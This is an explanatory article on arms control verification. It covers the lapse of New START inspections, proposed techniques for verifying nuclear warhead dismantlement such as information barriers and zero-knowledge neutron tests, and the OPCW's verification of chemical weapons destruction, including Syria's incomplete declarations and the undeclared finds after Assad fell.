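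The later evidence on the bombers favours Russia. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) quotes an Air Force official who called making about 30 B-52s nuclear-capable again "relatively easy". The $4.5 million works out to about $150,000 per aircraft, which is very little for a strategic bomber. The conversion may well have complied with the treaty, but it was a very weak barrier to reconstitution.

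There is less evidence about the tubes. The defence news site TWZ notes that nobody outside the navy knows how much effort reopening them would take. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, the two countries had worked out additional procedures to address Russia's concern, but Russia could use them only once inspections resumed, which never happened.

### After the inspections stopped

New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year, and both used all of them until 2019. The two countries agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped sending data and notifications.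 The United States withheld its own in response.

Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Before 2020, inspectors at a missile or submarine base received a list giving the number of warheads on each deployed missile, then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, inspectors would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them in ten random picks, a serious risk for a government that wanted to cheat.

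Without these checks, American confidence declined, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The department had high confidence that Russia didn't greatly exceed the treaty's limits in 2024. But it couldn't rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year. Russia had reported 1,549 in its last declaration, so two more would have put it over the limit. The department acknowledged that even full inspections wouldn't have removed all doubt about the exact number.

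New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, but without verification, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. The United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, and Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. In late September, Russia's government was still complaining that talks were overdue, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks need reducing, as Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but this falls far short of an agreement on inspections.

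When the treaty expired, the United States also lost its best argument for conversion, that Russia could always come and check. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force is prepared to restore nuclear weapons to the entire B-52 fleet if ordered to. It can rearm the bombers it converted, but not the ones that crews cut up in Arizona.

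## Verifying nuclear warhead dismantlement without revealing the design

Under the INF and START treaties, inspectors could look closely at a missile because its owner had already taken out the nuclear device. To verify that a country has dismantled a warhead, they would have to inspect that device and confirm that it was real and that its parts had been taken out of use, without learning how it was built. No treaty has yet required this. New START didn't even limit the number of warheads in storage, as Podvig points out in *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023).

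An X-ray would probably show whether an object was a warhead, but it would also reveal the design. Governments hide their designs from rivals. They also have a legal reason for secrecy, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping any other country make nuclear weapons, and an international inspector may come from one of those other countries. The IAEA still expects its inspectors to reach "credible and independent conclusions".

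### Where a swap could happen

Most proposals involve four stages. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, describe a version that centres on the *pit*, the hollow plutonium sphere in the middle of the weapon. A host that wanted to cheat would have an opportunity at every stage:

1. *Authenticate.* Inspectors confirm that the object is a warhead. The host could offer a fake and keep the real one.
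2. *Seal.* Both sides seal the container and escort it to the dismantlement site. If the seals are weak, the host could switch containers on the way.
3. *Dismantle out of sight.* The host's technicians take the warhead apart behind curtains. They put the pit in a marked, opaque box and the other parts in an unmarked one. A hidden compartment could hold a dummy pit, so Hecla and Danagoulian suggest curtaining off the middle of a hall, away from the walls.
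4. *Account for the parts.* Inspectors measure the marked box and run a Geiger counter over the unmarked one to check that the pit isn't in there. The host could later take the pit back, unless it stays under seal until someone has turned the plutonium into another form.

Treaty inspectors have decades of practice with seals and searches, which cover the middle two stages. Authentication is the difficult part, because inspectors have to recognise a warhead without ever having been allowed to see its design.

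### Attributes

One approach is to check for a few properties, or *attributes*, that any warhead of the relevant kind should have. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, list six. In the same year, American scientists demonstrated a system that tested for all six to a Russian delegation, using a real weapon component:

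| Attribute | What the component had to show |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Its characteristic gamma rays, well above chance |
| It is weapons-grade | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
| There is enough of it | At least 500 grams |
| It is old | Last purified before 1997 |
| It is metal | No sign of plutonium oxide |
| It is symmetrical | No bank of detectors more than 15% from the average |

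The symmetry test compared the counts from eight banks of neutron detectors. If the banks averaged 1,000 counts, each had to record between 850 and 1,150. A ball in the middle of the container would pass, but a lump at one side would fail if the nearest bank counted 1,200.

Weapons contain plutonium metal, whereas reactor fuel is often oxide. The system reported oxide only if a neutron measurement and a particular gamma ray both indicated it. Otherwise it reported that oxide was absent, so an unclear result counted in the host's favour. The usual rule for former nuclear sites is the reverse.

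The thresholds had to be loose enough to fit every design and reveal nothing about any of them. The United States had already published that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams. But if a real pit held 4 kilograms, its owner could divide the metal into seven pieces of about 570 grams, present each as a separate warhead, and get credit for seven while giving up the plutonium from one. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have agreed on thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass.

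This matters a great deal if a treaty counts warheads, but may not if the goal is to put a certain tonnage of plutonium under guard.

### Templates

The alternative is to measure a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine and compare the others with that measurement, called the *template*. The two sides don't have to agree in public on what a warhead weighs or how wide its parts are, because the equipment compares the measurements without displaying them. Kane and colleagues argue that this allows much tighter tolerances and the use of properties, such as component dimensions, that would be too secret to list as attributes.

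A template is useful only if the warhead it was made from is real. Hecla and Danagoulian suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes. Inspectors could also take warheads from several missiles and compare them with each other. If one missile in ten carried a fake, the chance that three random picks were all fakes would be about one in 1,000.

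That doesn't help with a type of warhead that is no longer deployed, and retired warheads are often the ones waiting for dismantlement. For warheads in storage, Kane and colleagues suggest measuring many that the host says are identical and deriving the template from the results. This would expose a few warheads that differed from the rest, but if the host had faked the entire batch, the fakes could all match each other.

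The template also needs protection between inspections. The inspectors can't take it home because it is secret, but they don't want to leave it with the host either. Kane and colleagues propose "dual key" storage, which neither side can open alone.

Even a good template doesn't identify a particular warhead. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) summarises tests at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Three radiation systems clearly distinguished different types of weapons and components, but telling apart individual items of the same type was very difficult. Inspectors still have to rely on seals to confirm that a warhead is the same one they sealed earlier.

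### The information barrier, part by part

Attributes and templates both require someone to measure secret properties. An *information barrier* is equipment that measures the secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed yes or no. The system that the Russian delegation saw in 2000 had these parts:

- *Detectors* recorded gamma rays and neutrons from the component.
- *Analyzers* turned the detector signals into spectra and counts.
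- A *computational block* compared the results with the six thresholds.
- A *data barrier* let only the yes-or-no answers through.
- A *display* showed those answers.
- A *security watchdog* shut the system down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

The scientists first measured unclassified plutonium in an open mode, so the Russian visitors could see that the readings made sense. Then they switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component. Finally, they repeated one of the unclassified measurements in secure mode, on a sample the Russians chose, to show that the system gave the same results.

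Such tests would detect faults in the equipment, but not necessarily deliberate tampering. The host worries that the equipment contains a hidden memory or transmitter that will leak the secret measurements. The inspector worries that it contains a hidden function that turns the lights green on command, or a program that recognises the test samples and works properly only for them. Glaser and colleagues call the host's check *certification* and the inspector's check *authentication*.

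The host and the inspectors both need to check the inspection equipment, but each check undermines the other because whoever handles the equipment last could have altered it. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes what might have happened if the IAEA had supplied the equipment for inspections in the United States or Russia. The host would have examined it by undisclosed methods. If the host rejected the equipment, it might not have explained why or even returned it. If the host accepted the equipment, the IAEA would then have had to make sure nobody had tampered with it.

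A yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret even when the equipment works. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, considers a genuine item that contains caesium and either cobalt or yttrium, where the host wants to hide which. If the inspector already had reason to believe that the box held either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium, a "yes" would reveal that the item contained cobalt. The secret was one bit of information, and with a wide range of acceptable readings, a well-informed inspector could learn nearly 0.8 of it. A narrower range leaked much less but would also reject more genuine items. The host can't calculate the leak exactly because it doesn't know how much the inspector already knows.

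### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tried to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their example, Alice has two bags with equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly matched too, but the random marbles hide how many came from the bags. Alice could try to cover for unequal bags by making one pair of buckets unequal,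 but there is only a one-in-ten chance that Bob would leave her that pair.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* uses bubbles in place of the marbles. A machine fires neutrons at the warhead, and detectors behind it record how many get through at each point. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in place so that a camera can count it. The tubes contain no electronics, so nobody has to check their software for hidden functions.

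Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference between what a real warhead lets through and an agreed total. With a total of 1,000 bubbles, three detectors might look like this:

| Detector | Secret preload | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 370 | 1,120 |
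| 3 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

A real warhead brings every detector to about 1,000 counts, a number the inspector knew beforehand. The fake leaves an excess of 120 on the second detector. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so this excess is very unlikely to be chance.

The preload also has to vary randomly. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in the first detector every time, only the 400 from the warhead would vary, typically by about 20, and an inspector who saw enough repetitions could work out the 400 from the spread. If the preload comes from a neutron source with its own natural randomness, the total typically varies by about 32 whatever is inside the warhead.

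A dishonest host could still prepare a preload to suit the fake, so the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind the template warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, there is a 50% chance that each set ends up behind the warhead it was prepared for. The chance of this happening in five rounds in a row is one in 32, or about 3%. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

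The host's secrets are safe only if the objects match. A mismatch leaves a pattern that reveals something about the objects, which should deter cheating. But an honest host who put a warhead slightly out of position might reveal something too. Glaser and Goldston suggest that someone photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host could then examine the detectors in private and release them if they seemed to reveal no secrets, and the inspector could use the photographs to check that nobody had changed them.

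In 2014 the three researchers published simulations of the method in *Nature*, using an agreed total of 5,000 bubbles. The test object contained tungsten rings, and the simulated detectors showed a visible difference when 543 grams, or 7% of the tungsten, were removed.

### Steel cubes and seven detectors

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method with real neutrons. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. They placed seven preloaded bubble detectors behind it and added up ten exposures for each test, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They tested one matching pattern and four fakes:

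| Object under the hood | Chance of a deviation this large if the objects matched |
|---|---|
| Same pattern | 47% |
| Mirror image | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube missing | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching pattern left only noise, and the detectors easily exposed the first three fakes, but the last was harder to detect. It would have failed if the two sides had agreed to reject any result that a matching pattern had less than a 5% chance of producing, but it would have passed with a 1% threshold. An inch of steel stops 44% of the neutrons and an inch of aluminium stops 27%, so exchanging one cube changed the counts relatively little. Using more bubbles or repeating the test would make such a fake easier to detect.

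Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's chances of escaping detection in a more ambitious fraud. In their example, only the reference among ten objects is real, and the test misses one mismatch in ten. The host prepares nine preloads for the fakes and one for the real warhead, and hopes that the inspector happens to match them to the right objects. The probability of escaping detection is 19% in one round and about 4% in two.

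This experiment shows that the basic comparison works. It used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it doesn't show that the method can recognise a warhead.

### Telling isotopes apart

The Princeton experiment used fast neutrons, which pass through different isotopes of plutonium in much the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian warn that a host could therefore swap a weapons-grade pit for one of the same shape made from reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to spare. To detect such a swap, Glaser and Goldston added a second test with slower neutrons. In their simulations, this test distinguished a plutonium ball with 93.7% plutonium-239 from one with 81.2%.

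Hecla and Danagoulian used neutrons of much lower energy, between 1 and 10 electronvolts. In this range, each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons at a few particular energies, which leaves a distinctive set of gaps in the beam's energy spectrum. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the neutrons' arrival times reveal their energies. To hide the pit's shape, the host places a mask in front of it that is thicker where the pit is thinner, so that together they look like a flat plate.

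This test was a computer simulation. It distinguished a weapons-grade pit from a reactor-grade one with about 100,000 neutrons, which a small accelerator could supply in about 12 seconds. When the mask contained extra plutonium of unknown composition, the simulated inspectors could narrow the pit's share of plutonium-239 only to between 70% and 93%. That range still reveals something about the pit, but the host could widen it with a thicker mask.

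Two years later, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) ran the experiment, reported in *A physical cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten to represent its two main isotopes. The genuine object was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 of tungsten. A stack of metal plates, whose composition the inspectors wouldn't know, replaced the mask. In measurements of about five minutes per object, the system rejected cylinders with 50% and 90% tungsten. The researchers also tested a box with the same layers as the genuine cylinder, designed to be indistinguishable from it head-on. It was, but it failed when they turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees. A matching cylinder passed at every angle.

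The fakes differed a lot from the original, and Engel and Danagoulian say someone still has to prove that no other combination of materials could imitate plutonium. Explosives are also nearly opaque to such slow neutrons, so the host has to remove the pit before the measurement. The inspectors would authenticate the pit only after the host had dismantled the warhead behind the curtains, so they would rely heavily on having searched that area well.

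### From the laboratory to inspections

The most serious official attempt was the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on verifying plutonium from weapons. According to Mayhew, the equipment would have used red and green lights to show whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), inspectors would then have sealed the container, followed it to a conversion plant and measured it again. The host would have converted the plutonium out of sight into a form that was no longer secret, and inspectors would have measured the result.

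This was a good plan for keeping plutonium out of weapons. Once the shape was no longer secret, inspectors wouldn't have needed an information barrier. But the answers to the three questions couldn't show that the plutonium came from a warhead, so inspectors couldn't have used the plan to count dismantled warheads.

The parties hadn't agreed on how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay, or when the plutonium would count as irreversibly removed. One unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, which is small compared with nuclear weapons budgets. In 2002 the American and Russian governments ended the study, declaring that it had fulfilled its mandate. Scientists from both countries kept working on a prototype and tested it as late as 2010, but neither government ever placed any plutonium under the scheme.

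Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. In a 2009 exercise they exchanged roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons playing the inspectors. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries also built an information barrier together, so that neither had to trust a machine the other had designed alone.

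A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), has brought together more than 25 countries since 2014. It divided dismantlement into 14 steps, from taking the warhead off its missile to disposing of the material. In 2019 France and Germany ran an exercise for the partnership at a research centre in Jülich, where inspectors tried to track the parts of a mock warhead. These exercises are useful for finding gaps in procedures, but they are weaker evidence about how a real inspection would go, because the hosts had no real secrets to lose and very little reason to cheat.

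### Checking that a site has no warheads

Inspectors can avoid most of these difficulties if they only have to confirm that warheads are absent, because an honest host has no warhead in the building for the equipment to measure. Podvig proposes that the United States and Russia move their shorter-range nuclear weapons away from the bases that would use them, and let inspectors check that the old storage sites are empty. Neither country would have to reveal how many weapons it has. Russia might find this easier to accept than warhead counts. In 2020 it called American proposals for verifying a freeze on all warheads "unacceptable".

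On 8 March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and its partners tested the idea at a former air defence base near Menzingen in Switzerland. Inspectors compared the site with a diagram and chose two bunkers to enter. The hosts could first cover sensitive equipment while the inspectors watched the door to make sure nobody took anything out. Under the rules, containers too small for a warhead needed no radiation test. For a larger container, the test depended on whether it had room for enough shielding to hide a warhead's radiation.

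The organisers had prepared four more bunkers for radiation tests, two with radioactive material and two with empty containers. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues (2023), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, report that the detectors easily detected the material. A neutron source produced 4,485 counts, far more than the 28 needed to raise an alarm. But the neighbouring empty container also raised an alarm, with 45 counts.

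The container was empty, and the neutrons were leaking in from the source in the neighbouring bunker. The inspectors had set their threshold from a background measurement outdoors, because they couldn't move the container out of the bunker to take one inside. When the organisers removed the sources and measured again, they got only 1.5 counts. The gamma-ray test on the other empty container also came close to a false alarm, with 130 counts above background against a threshold of 146. This was probably because the inspectors had pointed the detector in a different direction when they measured the background.

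In a real inspection, such a false alarm could cause a diplomatic crisis. Lepowsky and colleagues also worry that inspectors could miss a real weapon, because a host could hide a radioactive source nearby during the background measurement and then remove it. The inspectors set the alarm at four standard deviations above background, so if the hidden source raised the background from 13 counts to 100, the threshold would rise from about 27 to 140, and a weak signal from a real weapon might go unnoticed.

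An empty bunker also shows only that the warheads aren't in that bunker. The host may have moved them to an agreed central store or to a barn. It could also keep the nuclear components separately in containers too small for the inspectors to check.

### Warhead records and open demonstrations

Inspectors would start from a country's declaration of its warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a working prototype that lets a country commit to its warhead records without disclosing them. Others can't read the records and the country can't change them later, but it can prove mathematically that they comply with a treaty. The prototype combines different hash functions, the formulas used to make the commitment, so that neither side has to trust only the other's. Such a system would make it much harder to alter a warhead's history after the fact. It couldn't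 show that the object in the container was a warhead, or that the country had listed all its warheads. Glaser and Goldston call the problem of unlisted warheads very important, but their method doesn't address it either.

With no treaty in force, a country could also act alone. In a 2025 UNIDIR report, which *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* summarises, Tamara Patton and Podvig suggest that a government could prove its own compliance by publishing a detailed protocol, using open data and perhaps inviting independent observers to watch. This might work well for an emptied storage site, which a government can open to visitors. To prove that it had dismantled a warhead, a government would still have to show the observers that the warhead had been real.

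## Destroying chemical weapons stockpiles, and what Syria did not declare

Chemical weapons inspectors have fewer secrets to work around than nuclear inspectors, who may have to verify a warhead without learning how it works. They can open a shell, test its contents and watch it being destroyed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans these weapons entirely, and inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that its member countries declared. But Syria declared only part of its programme, and it used chemical weapons again after handing over all the chemicals it had declared.

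### From declaration to destruction

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member countries, carries out the inspections, starting from each country's own declaration. The treaty's rules, available online as FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, require a government to declare the total amount of each chemical and the coordinates of every storage site, with a map of the bunkers. For each site, the government must list the number of shells, bombs and containers of each type, and how much each one nominally holds. It must list empty chemical munitions too.

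If the government has sent or received more than a tonne of a chemical weapon in any year since 1946, it also declares the other country and the date. This helps a little in checking that a declaration is complete, because the same shipment should appear in the other country's declaration.

From then on, the government can move weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Inspectors identify the chemicals and count the munitions. They also seal the stores so they can tell whether anyone has removed weapons during the count.

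The treaty defines destruction as converting the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making weapons. The word "essentially" implies that the standard depends on how much effort it would take to reverse the process, as in data erasure. A plant can, for example, neutralize nerve agent with caustic soda, which leaves a far less dangerous liquid. A chemist might conceivably recover something useful from the liquid, but starting again with fresh ingredients would be much easier.

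Countries can choose how to destroy their chemical weapons, but they can't dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Armies did all three in earlier decades. Burial is an especially poor method because somebody can dig the weapons up again.

Chemical weapons have to be destroyed in a specially equipped plant. Its owner gives the OPCW drawings, flow rates, temperatures and the expected efficiency, so that inspectors can judge beforehand whether the process will work. They stay at the plant while it runs, check what goes in against the inventory, and confirm that the plant has destroyed it.

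The treaty set four deadlines for destroying the most dangerous category of chemical weapons, which includes nerve agents and mustard gas. The last column applies these deadlines to a stockpile of 30,000 tonnes, slightly more than the United States declared.

| Years after the treaty came into force | Share destroyed | Tonnes destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 300 |
| 5 | 20% | 6,000 |
| 7 | 45% | 13,500 |
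| 10 | 100% | 30,000 |

The slow start gave countries time to build and test their plants. Percentages also let two rivals shrink their stockpiles at the same rate, so neither had to disarm far ahead of the other.

But these are percentages of the declared stockpile. Suppose a country has 1,000 tonnes and declares 800. When it reports 45% destroyed, it has destroyed 360 tonnes, or 36% of its actual stockpile. When it reports 100%, it still has 200 tonnes, even though inspectors at the plant have seen nothing wrong.

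OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* describes the separate rules for factories. The government first makes the factory unusable by disconnecting equipment, blocking pipes and cutting off access for heavy transport. It then destroys the buildings and equipment while inspectors watch. It must also destroy any moulds and dies used only to make metal parts for chemical munitions. The OPCW measures progress by how many tonnes of agent the factories could have made in a year, so the rules are meant to eliminate the capability to produce weapons. They remove only part of that capability, because the chemists keep their knowledge and can buy some of the ingredients almost anywhere.

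### The end of the declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. It was the last munition in the American stockpile, and the last declared by any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997. More than nine-tenths of this had belonged to Russia, which declared roughly 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which declared nearly 30,000 (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*).

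The United States was very late in destroying its stockpile. The treaty allows no extension beyond 15 years, which set a final deadline of 2012, but the OPCW accepted a deadline of September 2023. Part of the delay came from a dispute over method. According to the head of a citizens' commission in Kentucky, the main challenge was persuading the military to neutralize the weapons there instead of incinerating them.

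This is still an impressive result, but it covers only declared stockpiles. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the treaty, so they had declared nothing. Old, abandoned weapons were still in the ground. A member could also have left weapons off its list, as Libya once did with some munitions. Rozei notes that Russia and Syria faced accusations of keeping secret stocks.

The OPCW included the word "declared" in the headline of its announcement, but further down it called the convention the most successful disarmament treaty "eliminating an entire class of weapons of mass destruction", which is more than its inspectors had verified.

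### Syria hands over its declared weapons

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, an area near Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, then agreed to give up chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention on 14 September.

The usual ten-year timetable didn't apply to Syria. The OPCW's Executive Council decides how and in what order any country that joins after 2007 must destroy its weapons (OPCW, 2025). The council wanted Syria's programme gone by mid-2014, while the country was in a civil war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

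A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations worked in Syria from October 2013 to September 2014. Trapp (2015) reports in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* that the mission verified the destruction of 13 facilities for producing and mixing agents and filling munitions, as well as Syria's declared empty munitions and isopropanol. Isopropanol, one of the two ingredients Syria used for sarin, is ordinary rubbing alcohol, so destroying it complied with the treaty but hardly reduced Syria's capability.

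The OPCW announced on 6 December 2013 that it had verified the destruction of all the empty munitions. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported this under the headline *All Syrian chemical weapons destroyed*, although the most toxic chemicals were still in Syria.

The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. Crews destroyed them on the American ship Cape Ray and at plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Peralta (2014) quotes Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, as saying that "an entire arsenal" of this kind had never before left a country during a civil war. The same news report cites Human Rights Watch evidence that the government had carried out chemical attacks that April. Inspectors later confirmed that the remaining declared factories had been destroyed, bringing the total to 27.

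No later evidence suggests that these inspections were wrong about the declared items. But Üzümcü's phrase was wrong, because inspectors could not know whether Syria had declared its entire arsenal. In April 2014, more than two months before the last shipment, several OPCW members questioned whether Syria's declaration was complete and accurate (OPCW, 2023). The OPCW then set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out.

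### How inspectors knew the list was incomplete

The team's first evidence was in Syria's own paperwork, which contained gaps and contradictions. To see how this works, suppose that a government declares 70 tonnes of an agent, but its import records show that it bought ingredients for 100. It might explain that its scientists used the other 30 tonnes in tests or destroyed them before joining the treaty. If it has no records of this, inspectors can't confirm the explanation or rule it out. (Iraq's missing records caused the same problem.)

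Samples can contradict a declaration more directly. Nerve agents break down into compounds that don't occur in nature and can persist for years in soil or concrete. If a laboratory finds such a compound at a site that a government says was never used for chemical weapons, the government has to explain it. By 2020 the OPCW had concluded, partly from samples, that Syria had produced nerve agents or loaded them into weapons at a factory it had declared but said was never used.

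OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine around the town of Latamneh in March 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals left the country. Syria had therefore either hidden sarin and its ingredients in 2013 or made more later. The attacks alone couldn't show which, but either way Syria had a chemical weapon after inspectors had verified that its declared chemicals were destroyed.

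Chlorine is harder to verify because it has ordinary uses, such as treating drinking water. It becomes a chemical weapon under the treaty only when someone intends to use it as one. Syria might therefore have to declare only one of two identical cylinders in the same warehouse.

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the March 2017 attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every open question about its original list. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote or hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any country. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes how Syria responded by cooperating even less. According to a UN press release, the assessment team and Syrian officials held no consultations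 for more than two and a half years, until late 2023.

Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021, which Al-Bab attributes to discoveries by investigators. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) puts the total under Assad at 20. If a government admits only what inspectors have already found, even a long series of amendments is very little evidence about what they haven't found.

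The OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), states that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared factories and that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals they received. It also states that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised since 2014, 19 were unresolved, and these involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

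Every certificate for a declared item could therefore be true while Syria still had chemical weapons. The full monthly reports made this clear, but someone who read only the sections on destruction could easily have concluded that Syria had disarmed.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed known chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from what its foreign minister called "radicals". Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the air strikes were one reason it was hard to trace what remained. A strike may well destroy a weapon, but nobody counts the building's contents first, so inspectors can't match the debris to an inventory.

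The new government let inspectors in, gave them tens of thousands of pages of documents and arranged interviews with experts from the old programme. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the interviews supported the conclusion that Assad's government had not declared its whole programme. The OPCW began a full reassessment, including a new inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

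Assad had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that over 100 more might have been involved in chemical weapons work. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, and at least four of them appeared to be ones that Syria should have declared. At that rate, 100 locations would include about 20 that should have been declared, but this estimate may be too high because inspectors presumably started with the most suspicious ones.

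At one site, a team sampled decaying buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. A second set of samples contained another agent. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after someone had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW had repeatedly asked the government to protect such sites. Until inspectors have counted and sealed what is at a site, a government can lose it by accident or remove it deliberately.

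The inspectors left Syria on 17 March because of the war between Iran and the US-Israeli alliance, and returned once it was safer. In May they made the largest find so far. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in the coastal north and the centre of the country. Syrian officials counted 54 bombs like those used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 rockets or similar munitions like those used at Ghouta in 2013, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. The officials also reported materials for making sarin, and had detained 18 people, including senior officers and former weapons scientists.

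In June Syria amended its declaration. The UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting on 3 September, lists the additions as another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where the government was storing the finds. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria originally declared, but that declaration had omitted at least one.

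In August inspectors checked the stored items against the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 bombs. They had not verified the destruction of any chemical munitions from Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, so they were much less dangerous than filled ones. But the OPCW had verified the destruction of all Syria's declared empty munitions in 2013, so Syria can't have declared these bombs then. The Syrian officials counted 54 bombs in May, so the August operation apparently didn't include all of them.

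On 24 November, Sabrina Dallafior, who became head of the OPCW in 2026, told its annual conference that a team had identified more suspected equipment earlier that month. The team believes the equipment was for producing or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

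### Russia's objections

For more than ten years, Russia, which was Assad's main ally, has accused the OPCW of politicising the case. At the September meeting, its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called for clear evidence that the new finds belonged to Assad's government. He pointed out that armed groups had controlled large parts of Syria during the war and that the Islamic State had also used chemical weapons.

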